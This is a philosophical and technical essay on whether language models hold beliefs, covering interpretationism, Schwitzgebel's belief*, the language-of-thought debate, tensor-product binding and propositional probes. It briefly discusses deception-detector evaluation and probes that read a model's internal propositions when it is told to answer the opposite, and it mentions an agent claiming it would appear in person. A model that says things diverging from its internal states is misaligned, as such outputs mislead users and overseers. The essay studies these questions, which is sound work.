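Under both descriptions the robot opens the chest, though under the second it thinks the key is probably in the drawer. To get from the first description to the second, we divide the credence in "chest" by three and triple the value of every outcome in which the key is in the chest. We also double the credence in "drawer" and halve the value of every outcome in which the key is in the drawer. These changes cancel in any choice we could offer the robot, as long as the choice doesn't affect where the key is. Asking the robot where the key is doesn't help, because answering is also a choice. We can prefer the first description only if we restrict what the robot may want, for example by assuming that a key is worth the same wherever it is.

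Smolin and Wilder handled this problem by telling language models what to want. In one version of their task, a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses one point if it doesn't. For a model with credence p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). They set this threshold at 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent by varying r. If a model adopts the stated payoffs, its choice shows whether its credence is above or below the threshold. Of the three models they examined most closely, GPT-5.6 Terra followed these thresholds most closely. The two weaker models departed from them, so an observer who assumed they wanted what they were told to want would get their beliefs wrong.

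### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

Speech adds a third unknown, the meaning of the speaker's words. If a stranger utters the same sentence every time it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining. It may also mean that it is dry, if the stranger is wrong about the weather every time. Davidson called the task of understanding someone from scratch radical interpretation. His interpreter starts from behaviour, especially from which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances, and has to "deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning". The interpreter can do this by following a principle of charity, which is to prefer readings on which the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson thought there were no facts about a speaker's beliefs that a fully informed interpreter could not find out.

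In 1974, Lewis instead imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what goes on inside him, and asked what those facts settle about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis's constraints are also about making sense of Karl. Karl's beliefs should be roughly those his evidence supports, his desires should be ones that a person with his life might have, and together they should give him reasons for what he does. These constraints count against the second description of the robot unless something in its history explains why it would care so much about finding keys in chests.

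Davidson's interpreter could study a language model without looking at its weights. Lewis's interpreter would know all the weights and all the training text, and could treat the text as a record of the model's evidence. But neither would require the weights to contain a sentence before attributing a belief. The physical facts matter to Lewis because they determine which interpretation fits best, whatever format the model stores information in.

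Dennett turned the idea into a method of prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical composition, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent. In the third approach, which Dennett called the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its circumstances, then predict that it will do what makes sense. For Dennett, any system we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This risks counting thermometers as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report the usual reply, that the intentional stance has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

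Dennett denied that belief is just a convenience for the observer, though the intentional stance can make it sound like one, as Shevlin (2026) stresses in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. Dennett thought the stance works because there are "real patterns" in what believers do, which someone who knew only the physics would miss. The stance also gives inner sentences a modest role. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), an explicit inner representation of a proposition might be enough for believing it, but it isn't necessary.

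Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose three measures for judging whether the stance works well enough: its predictions should be accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify in advance, and be easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second, since we have no separate way of telling when the apple wants this. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee and believes the café sells it does well on all three, although a complete physical description of the friend would be more accurate.

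Their example for language models is a professor called Lu. If we tell a model that Lu teaches French history, it may add that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A complete account of the weights and the training data would explain this, but nobody could use it to predict the next answer. The hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a French historian, and has ordinary beliefs about historians, is easy to use and mostly right. It may even help when the model makes something up. If the model states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, we could no longer use the hypothesis to predict them. If this happened on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

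### Belief as a trait

Interpretationists describe belief from an observer's point of view, whereas Schwitzgebel keeps the pattern but doesn't require the observer. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines superficialism about a property as the view that readily observable facts, not deeper ones, constitute having it. A superficialist about human beauty, for example, thinks that only the shape and colour of the body's surface matter. Schwitzgebel counts more as superficial in the case of belief, including three kinds of disposition that a person might have in believing, for instance, that plaid dungarees are hideous.

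- Behavioural dispositions include calling the dungarees hideous when asked and refusing to wear them.
- Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of them.
- Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter other mental states, such as a lower opinion of the taste of a friend who buys a pair.

The surface does not include brain states or low-level processing. Every disposition on the list has exceptions, and nobody could write the list out in full. Someone who thinks the dungarees are hideous may stay quiet to spare a friend's feelings, or may wear them to drive away an unwanted suitor, in which case wearing them is part of what it is to think them hideous.

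Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her sociable, but her extraversion is the sociable pattern itself, so a creature with a different brain and the same pattern would be just as extraverted. Similarly, if an alien whose inner structure was completely different from ours recoiled from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who did, most of us would say that it found them hideous. We would say that a being with our inner structure but none of these tendencies did not find them hideous.

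Schwitzgebel also argues from usefulness. Suppose we discovered that our friend Jordan had an unusual inner structure, and we decided to say that Jordan "schmelieves" things while everyone else believes them. We would soon want a word for what Jordan and the others have in common, because we use it to predict which presents they will like and what they will do next. Schwitzgebel thinks this common feature is what we meant by "belief" all along, or should have meant.

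Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief is less persuasive for someone who wants to change a system as well as predict it. Two models that give the same answers may respond differently to the same edit, so an engineer who needs to predict the edit's effect needs a concept of inner structure in addition to the concept of belief. Schwitzgebel can accept this. He does not object to studying inner structure and denies only that it determines what a system believes.

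### Five conditions, Paris and cobalt

Schwitzgebel counts experiences among the relevant dispositions, so he cannot say that a language model fully believes something without first deciding whether it is conscious. Belief* leaves out experiences. A language model has the belief* that P to the extent that it meets five conditions.

1. Asked directly about P, it consistently gives P or something equivalent.
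2. It often brings P in when P bears on some other question.
3. It rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it usually states that consequence or moves into a state that makes stating it easier.
5. All this stays fairly stable unless evidence against P comes up.

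A model with the belief* that Paris is the capital of France would say so when asked. It would infer that a minister who has just landed in the French capital is in Paris, and it would not change its answer to Lyon if a user asked again. Schwitzgebel found that language models were very stable on common knowledge of this kind and used it well in inferences. He thought this was probably enough for belief*.

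His other example is that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is in that position. It answered iron, then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27 and said that this was iron. It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it was simply right or wrong. The model therefore failed the first condition. It also failed the third and fifth, because within this single answer it denied P and then reversed itself without new evidence.

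Yet the list was correct. The model may have had the belief* that cobalt has atomic number 27 but not the one about cobalt's position, much as Jack can go from a name to an apartment but not from an apartment to a name. Belief* doesn't distinguish a model that retrieves a fact from one that reliably derives it. If the model had always written out the list before answering, it would have met the first condition, even though it would have been working out the answer each time.

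Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet the conditions on matters outside common knowledge. GPT-4.5, for instance, was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. He added that the situation was changing fast, and later models have done better on related tests. Even so, GPT-5 failed Calderon and colleagues' test of knowledge on many facts that it had encoded, at least when it answered without reasoning first. Smolin and Wilder's varied requests come closer to testing the first two conditions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Neither study repeats Schwitzgebel's questions or tests in general whether models draw the obvious consequences of what they say.

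The case for attributing belief is weaker on stability. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to start with. The two models were not among the strongest, and the cases were uncertain ones, such as who the werewolf was, where people also talk themselves into different views. But the fifth condition allows a change of mind when there is new evidence, and the models received no new evidence here.

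A person can have a belief without every answer they give fitting it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", though they know that it was Noah, and we don't conclude that they lack the belief about Noah. Schwitzgebel also sets a modest standard, holding that an attribution of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

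### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges for each reply. Millière and Buckner present it as a counterexample to the Turing test, but it is also a problem for any view on which having the right dispositions is enough for belief. The machine could give good answers to a thousand differently worded questions about the French capital, but it would retrieve each answer from a separate database entry.

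Nobody could build the table. If a conversation has 100 turns and only ten sensible remarks are possible at each, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But this doesn't help superficialists much, because their claim about what belief is should hold for imaginary cases too. Schwitzgebel says that if outward behaviour is all that matters, a lump of balsa wood that always acted like a believer would be one. On his own view, the table would presumably be an in-between case, since it would have no experiences, but it would still have belief*.

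Block's machine is a problem for interpretationists too. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even if ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled someone for an hour, we would explain its behaviour better by treating it as a lookup table, because this also predicts its blunders. That argument doesn't extend to Block's machine, which makes no blunders and whose table is far too large for anyone to predict with. By their three measures, the machine seems to have beliefs. To exclude it, an interpretationist has to add a condition about what goes on inside, as some do.

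The machine's thousand answers about Paris have no common source, so changing one row leaves the other 999 as they were. A map that a system uses for many purposes would be a common source, and so would a vector that many later computations use. Someone who finds Block's example convincing therefore has a reason to require some inner organisation, but not to require an inner sentence.

Actual language models work differently from Block's machine. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that isn't in it. A strict superficialist can use this only as evidence about how a model would respond to new questions, but someone who also puts a condition on a system's internal workings can use it directly to judge whether the model meets that condition.

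### Circles and causes

Defining belief by desire and desire by belief looks circular. The standard reply is to define them all at once, with a technique that Lewis developed from the work of Frank Ramsey. We write down everything we take to be true of the states in question, then replace each name of a state with a variable. For one belief and one desire, the result might begin like this:

There are states x and y such that seeing rain through the window usually puts a person in x, putting on a new suit usually puts a person in y, and a person in both usually takes an umbrella.

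The state x is the belief that it is raining, and y is the desire to stay dry, but neither "belief" nor "desire" appears in the definition. Schwitzgebel relies on this technique for his cognitive dispositions, which would otherwise make his definition of belief circular. The states x and y could be overlapping conditions of a whole brain or network rather than separate parts of it. The technique removes the circularity but doesn't guarantee a single solution. The states of the robot with a credence of 0.6 and the robot with a credence of 0.2 fill the same roles in producing choices, so we still need Lewis's constraints on what a believer may reasonably think and want.

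Another worry is that dispositions explain too little. We say that the robot opened the chest because it believed the key was inside. If the belief is just a disposition to do things like opening the chest, this explanation resembles saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Krzysztof Posłajko, to whom Schwitzgebel is replying, thinks that people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause what we do.

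Schwitzgebel answers that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause of that kind. A glass breaks because it is fragile, and a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential. If we know the glass was fragile, we can infer that it didn't need a hammer blow to break and that its neighbours on the shelf may break too. Similarly, if we know what the robot believes, we can infer that it didn't open the chest by accident and that it will send other people there to look. These explanations leave out what it is about the glass's structure that makes it fragile, and what it is about the robot that makes it go to the chest. A dispositionalist agrees that the robot's behaviour has an inner cause and leaves it to engineers to find, whereas Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think that a scientific account of belief has to be about that cause.

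### Consciousness as a requirement

Schwitzgebel thinks that a being with all the right behaviour but no experience would be at best a borderline believer. He again appeals to what we care about, which includes how our friends feel as well as what they will do. For example, we would hesitate to say that a woman finds dungarees hideous if she condemned them aloud but privately delighted in them.

But we might hesitate about the woman in this last case because her delight suggests that she really likes dungarees. A system without feelings has none to contradict its behaviour, so her case doesn't tell us what to say about such a system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that feelings are not required for belief. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. Shevlin adds that psychologists regularly attribute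 unconscious attitudes to people, and explain the behaviour of animals as simple as insects without assuming that they are conscious.

The dispute has limited practical effect, because Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time and people to need a way of talking about machines in the meantime. Suppose someone moves the pills in a hospital while a nursing robot is away. The robot returns, goes to the old drawer, says the pills are supposed to be there, and asks whether anyone has moved them. We will want to say it believed they were in the drawer. The careful word is "believed*", but Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk and that "belief" will eventually come to mean what "belief*" means now.

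### Truth as the norm of belief

Bernard Williams said that beliefs aim at truth. Someone who believes that Lyon is the capital of France is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it is not. This suggests an objection to attributing beliefs to language models. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting likely text, which is often false. For example, it rewards a model for continuing a flat-earther's blog post with more flat-earth claims.

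A belief differs from a supposition in how the believer treats evidence. Both can be false, so it isn't enough to reply that the nursing robot's belief about the pills was false. The robot stops going to the old drawer once it learns that the pills have moved, while someone who only supposes, for the sake of argument, that they are there can go on supposing it. A dispositionalist can therefore build the norm of truth into the pattern of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel's fifth condition partly does. A critic who thinks a believer must also be answerable to a standard, whatever its dispositions, will ask where that standard comes from. One answer, which Millière and Buckner report from work by Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that it comes from later training. When people rank a model's responses partly by factual accuracy, training selects inner states because they help the model get the world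 right, and those states can then be wrong by the standard that shaped them.

Murray Shanahan's early doubts about belief in language models concerned this norm. In an essay first circulated in 2022, he argued that a bare language model cannot believe anything in the full sense, because it only models which words are likely to follow others and has no way to check them against the world. He allowed that a larger system built around such a model might be different. Many systems are now of this larger kind, including the chatbots Shevlin lists, which analyse users' pictures and videos, search the web and operate other software. These systems can discover that something they said is false. We need tests to find out whether they then withdraw it and keep it withdrawn.

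### Which language models qualify

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as calling ChatGPT a cognitive agent "on par with humans". As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that people who use ChatGPT reliably and literally say that it answers questions, which gives us an initial justification for thinking that it does. They then argue that answering a question requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to respond, and that these require more beliefs and intentions, so the justification extends to the whole network of attitudes.

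If answering a question requires a rich network of attitudes, anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has one can reverse the last step and conclude that it doesn't literally answer questions. McCarthy avoided this difficulty by attributing mental qualities one at a time.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend everyday attribution more cautiously. They treat it as a reasonable default, like our assumption that other people have minds, which we should give up if we find a good reason to. ELIZA's users had such a reason once they saw how it worked. With language models, the reason people usually give is that matrix multiplication or next-token prediction already explains what the models do. This is a good reason only if that explanation competes with the one in terms of belief and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a model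 could meet its training goal by learning arithmetic. And since any output could be explained as next-token prediction, that explanation doesn't help us predict which outputs we'll get. Their conclusion is limited to beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, and they are much more hesitant about consciousness.

Lederman and Mahowald offer a different kind of evidence, based on language models' ability to introduce new names. When asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, a model can call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and go on using the name correctly. A photocopy of "Robespierre" refers to Robespierre because someone once wrote the original, but there is no original use of "Marion Starlight" to copy. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the user's intentions could meet this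 requirement, but reply that the name would still seem to refer if a random process had produced the prompt. They conclude that the example is some evidence that models have attitudes, though it depends on the impression that the new name refers to Robespierre, which they concede a sceptic could reject.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on language agents, programs that use a language model to observe, remember and plan. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a file of observations and plans in ordinary English, and consulted the relevant ones before acting. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. Those conversations are hard to make sense of without attributing that goal to the agent.

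These agents do contain sentences, so they are a poor test of whether a system could have beliefs without any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent's belief that P is the state of having a sentence with that content in its file. But on a dispositional view, having the sentence counts as believing it only because of what the agent does with it. If the file said that the party was at noon and the program never retrieved that line, the agent would turn up at the wrong time, as if it had not been told. If a network without such a file behaved as the party planner did, dispositionalists would attribute the same beliefs to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on Stalnaker's formula, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes around it in ways that serve its goals.

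Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 thinking of chatbots as playing roles. We can then predict what a chatbot will say from its character's beliefs, as we do with a character in a novel, and leave open whether the system has any beliefs of its own. This approach fits some behaviour very well. Shevlin describes a version of Claude that ran a vending business in Anthropic's offices and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Attributing a real belief about its clothes to the model would help us predict only more talk of the same kind.

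Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires an actor. An improviser's character sounds angry because the improviser really intends it to. One could reply that the beliefs behind a chatbot's character are those of the many people who wrote its training text. Shevlin thinks this reply fits older models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while they take in new information and act on it.

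An interpretationist can attribute a character's beliefs to the system playing it, without positing an actor behind the character, if those beliefs predict what the system does in nearly all circumstances, including how it handles new evidence. If the beliefs vanish as soon as the prompt changes, the system did not have them, or had them only while it kept up the character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives some reason to expect them to vanish, because changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have stable dispositions to act, and Millière and Buckner attribute this doubt to answers that changed between prompts. The answers of Smolin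 and Wilder's strongest models changed much less with the wording, but the experiments did not include an instruction to play someone who believes the opposite.

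## The argument that thought needs a sentence-like format

Dispositionalists leave psychologists and engineers to find out what makes a system behave like a believer. Fodor thought we could already say what kind of thing this is, at least in people. On his view, to believe that Jerry loves Paul is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence meaning that Jerry loves Paul.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describe believing that Jerry loves Paul as having an inner sentence with that meaning in a "B-Box", or belief box. The same sentence in a desire box would be a wish that Jerry loved Paul. A sentence is in the belief box if it plays a belief's usual role in reasoning and action, so the boxes need not be places in the brain. On this view each belief is a separate item, and William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph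 Garon argued that some networks cannot contain such items.

The inner sentences belong to a code, often called Mentalese, rather than to English or any other spoken language. The meaning of a complex symbol depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together, and the processes that operate on a symbol respond only to its form. Fodor argued in 1975 that the best psychological theories of the day assumed such a code, and that this was a good reason to think it existed (*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also adapted Noam Chomsky's arguments about language (*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

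### Productivity, systematicity and inference

The argument from productivity starts from how many thoughts a person could have.

1. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, including ones that nobody has had before.
2. A brain is finite, so it cannot have a separate ready-made state for each of them.
3. The best explanation is that people build thoughts from a limited stock of parts, using rules that can apply again to their own results.

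Someone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Anna doubts that Jerry loves Paul, and that Ben knows that Anna doubts it. A critic can reply that nobody lives long enough to think infinitely many thoughts, so the first premise describes an idealised person. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only two short thoughts.

1. Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry.
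2. If each thought were a single state without parts, it would be a coincidence that these abilities go together.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, anyone who can think one already has everything needed for the other.
4. So thoughts probably have parts that people can rearrange.

The argument concerns which thoughts someone can have, not which ones they believe. Someone can believe that Jerry loves Paul without believing that Paul loves Jerry. For the same reason, the reversal curse is not a clear counterexample. A model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still understand the statement that Tom Cruise is her son when it appears in a prompt.

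The argument from inference concerns what people do with their thoughts.

1. People can infer p from "p and q" whatever p and q are about.
2. A single process could do this for every subject only if it responded to something that all such thoughts have in common.
3. Inner sentences have a common form, so one process could find the "and" and copy out what comes before it.
4. So thoughts probably have a form to which the processes of reasoning respond.

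All three are arguments to the best explanation, so their strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Maps have a kind of systematicity, since a map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. Leitgeb's networks move from "bird and penguin" to "bird" because the pattern for the first contains the pattern for the second. But an ordinary map cannot show that either the river is north of the mountain or Anna is lying, and a set of nodes does not show who loves whom. The three arguments therefore make a good case that thought has parts a thinker can recombine, but a weaker case that all thought has a sentence-like grammar.

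### The dilemma for networks

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used these arguments against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units. They pointed out that connectionists also think the mind represents the world. Connectionists label a network's nodes with what the nodes represent. The disagreement is about whether these representations have parts that the network's processes respond to.

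Labels on nodes can make this disagreement hard to see. If a researcher labels one node "Jerry loves Paul" and another "Paul loves Jerry", the labels contain the same three words even though the nodes have no parts in common. Removing the second node would leave the first working as before. Similarly, the three states of McCarthy's thermostat need not share a part that stands for the room.

Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network has no structured representations, its design doesn't explain why it can represent both thoughts, since an engineer could just as easily wire it to represent only one. If the network does have structured representations and processes that respond to their structure, then it implements a symbol system, much as the transistors in a laptop implement a word processor. Connectionists would have discovered what the symbols are made of, but the theory of thinking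 would still be about symbols.

The second possibility would undermine connectionism as a rival to Fodor's theory, but it wouldn't stop anyone from attributing beliefs to a network. A network that implements a language of thought has inner sentences, and if some of them play the right role, Fodor's own theory implies that it has beliefs. That the network merely implements a symbol system matters to psychologists who want a new theory of the mind, but hardly at all to someone asking whether a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France.

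### Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case

In 2018, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued for a related view of belief and against Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychologists can find out which relation by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. For example, people who act against a belief often feel uncomfortable and revise the belief to fit what they did, an effect psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

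A dispositionalist could add this tendency to the list of dispositions that make up a belief. But the list would not explain why its items go together, so that a person who says the shop is open also walks there and is surprised to find the door locked. A single stored representation that produces all three reactions would explain this, but it could be a map or a vector instead of a sentence.

In 2023, Quilty-Dunn, Mandelbaum and Nicolas Porot argued for a sentence-like format in particular, listing six marks of a language of thought.

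| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A representation has separate parts, and can lose or change one while keeping the others |
| Role-filler independence | "Jerry" is the same part whether Jerry loves or is loved |
| Predicate-argument structure | One part, such as "loves", applies to others, such as "Jerry" and "Paul" |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
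| Inferential promiscuity | Many kinds of reasoning can use the representation |
| Abstract content | A representation can be about fish in general without specifying how any fish looks |

They claim that the six properties tend to occur together, in perception as well as in deliberate reasoning, and in animals and infants as well as adults, though a language of thought need not have all six. People who are remembering several coloured shapes can forget a shape's colour and still remember its orientation, which suggests that the memory stores the two as separate parts. If a picture of a fish appears on a moving object, people are quicker to recognise the word "fish" when it later appears on the same object, so what they stored must be abstract enough to match both a picture and a word. When infants see one of two toys go into a cup but can't see which, they seem to work out which it was once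 the other toy appears elsewhere.

The infants' success is weaker evidence for logical operators than it looks. They might picture each toy in the cup and discard the picture that no longer fits, without symbols for "or" and "not". The evidence for separate parts is stronger, but a format could have separate parts without the other five marks.

### Smolensky's matrices

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered the dilemma by showing how a vector can represent structure. His method, the tensor product, multiplies a vector for each thing (a filler) by a vector for the part it plays (a role), then adds the results. McCoy and colleagues' account of roles in language models builds on this idea.

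Let the agent role, the one who loves, be (1, 0) and the patient role, the one who is loved, be (0, 1). Let Jerry be (1, 2) and Paul be (3, 1). To put Jerry in the agent role, we multiply each of Jerry's numbers by each of the role's numbers. Jerry's 1 gives the first row, 1 × 1 and 1 × 0, and his 2 gives the second row, 2 × 1 and 2 × 0. In the table below, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

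| | "Jerry loves Paul" | "Paul loves Jerry" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Jerry: [1 0 / 2 0] | Paul: [3 0 / 1 0] |
| Patient | Paul: [0 3 / 0 1] | Jerry: [0 1 / 0 2] |
| Sum | [1 3 / 2 1] | [3 1 / 1 2] |

If we had only added the vectors for Jerry and Paul, both sentences would have come out as (4, 3). The two matrices are different, and we can get the fillers back. To find the agent in the first matrix, we multiply each row by the agent's role and add up:

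- Row 1: (1 × 1) + (3 × 0) = 1
- Row 2: (2 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is Jerry. To find the patient in the second matrix, we use the role (0, 1) instead and get (3 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1 and (1 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2, which is Jerry again. The same vector for Jerry can therefore fill either role, as role-filler independence requires. The example omits "loves" because both sentences contain it, but a fuller version would give it its own role.

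### Are the parts really there?

With these simple roles, each filler just occupies its own column, so it is easy to see the parts. Other roles work equally well. Let the agent be (0.6, 0.8) and the patient (0.8, −0.6). "Jerry loves Paul" is now:

[0.6 0.8 / 1.2 1.6] + [2.4 −1.8 / 0.8 −0.6] = [3 −1 / 2 1]

The columns of the sum are (3, 2) and (−1, 1). Neither column is the vector for Jerry or Paul, and every entry depends on both of them. Yet multiplying the sum by the agent's role still gives (3 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 1 and (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. The result is exact because the two roles are at right angles and have length one. If they weren't at right angles, the result would also include part of Paul's vector.

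In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such parts are not actually present. Anyone who writes "Jerry loves Paul" on a page also writes "Jerry", but the vector for Jerry in the last matrix is only something we could calculate. They argued that it can't cause anything because it isn't present.

Their objection is right about the matrix on its own. We get the same four numbers by putting the filler (3, 2) in the role (1, 0) and the filler (−1, 1) in the role (0, 1), so we can't tell from the matrix alone which pair of fillers it contains. But suppose a later component of the network multiplies the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) and uses the result to select who should receive a valentine from Paul. The component's output is then Jerry's vector, and if we replaced Jerry with Anna in the matrix, Anna would get the card. The rest of the network uses Jerry's vector as a separate part, which seems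 enough for that part to have causal effects.

Whether a vector has parts therefore depends on the whole network, and researchers can investigate this with edits like those of McCoy and colleagues. Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a network can use tensor products but doesn't have to, so tensor products do not guarantee systematicity. A trained network's design doesn't guarantee it either, so researchers have to test for it. If the network is systematic, that may be because people's names appear in both roles in its training text.

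### Recombining familiar parts

The obvious test is to give a network new combinations of things it has learned. This is difficult with a large language model, because its training data may already contain almost any combination, so researchers train smaller networks on artificial data. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a word appears only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Standard transformers, the type of network that underlies most language models, score almost perfectly on these tests. But they failed almost completely on new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the notation in which the networks had to answer. After researchers removed those features, the networks did much better.

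In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules, so that it had to learn how to pick up a new language from a few examples. For instance, the network might be given "dax" with a red dot and "wif fep" with three green dots, then have to produce the dots for "dax fep". On new instructions, the network was as accurate as people and made some of the same mistakes.

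Critics found that the network failed in ways that a system with general rules should not. According to Millière and Buckner, its success depended on arbitrary details such as which label went with which meaning, and it could not handle more repetitions than its training examples contained. Someone who has grasped that "fep" means "three times" should have no trouble with a word that means "five times".

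Defenders can reply that people are not perfectly systematic either, so a network that makes human mistakes may be a better model of human thought than a flawless symbol system. This is a fair defence of mistakes that people also make, but it covers failures with extra repetitions only if people fail in the same way. Many different mechanisms could lead a network to pass or fail these tests, so we have to look inside the network to find out which one it uses.

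### Tags that say what belongs with what

Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer questions about it, a language model must keep track of which person belongs with which country. Psychologists and computer scientists call this the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use tags to track which person goes with which country. In their account, the activations for "Alice" and "France" each include a vector that marks the first pair, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" include vectors that mark the second. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the matching tag. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations for the first and second countries over 500 samples, so that differences between particular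 countries canceled out and the difference between the tags remained. They then used that difference to switch the two countries' tags without changing the text.

If the proposal is right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok, and LLaMA-30b did. Its accuracy on the original pairs dropped from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Switching the tags on the people instead had the same effect. When the researchers switched both, so that the tags matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

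Tags from one subject also worked in another. When the researchers replaced the tags in texts about three people with tags from a task about coloured shapes, accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for tags from the original task and about 30 percent with no tags. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound things together in another way.

These tags resemble a logician's variables. We could write the text as "x is Alice, x lives in the capital of France, y is Bob, y lives in the capital of Thailand", where x and y correspond to the model's tags. The model adds the tags to the vectors for the words, instead of combining them through products as Smolensky does. Addition is enough because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so "Alice" and "France" never have to fit into a single sum. Some of the structure therefore comes from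 the prompt, which is already a series of sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's weights hold the fact about Paris in a similar format.

### From tags to propositions

If a model marks which items belong together, an observer should be able to read whole propositions from its activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that does this for short texts about two people. Separate probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods, and the tool matches each of the others with the name whose tag is most similar. It outputs formulas such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

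Each text contained six propositions. The tool recovered exactly the right six for 97 percent of texts written from a simple template, 55 percent of those rewritten as stories, and 26 percent of stories translated into Spanish. The model answered every question correctly for 100, 93 and 40 percent of these texts respectively, so some of the decline is due to the model's difficulty with the texts rather than to the tool. When the researchers added the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model answered every question correctly for only 7 percent of the template texts, but the tool still recovered exactly the right six propositions for 98 percent. In texts about three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

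The formulas look like sentences of Mentalese, but part of their grammar comes from the tool. Countries occur only with "lives in" and foods only with "likes to eat", so the tool can supply the verb from the type of item. If a text said that Carol was born in Japan and lives in Italy, the tool would find two countries for Carol but could not distinguish her country of birth from the one she lives in. The results show that the model links Carol to Italy, but not that it has a separate part for "lives in".

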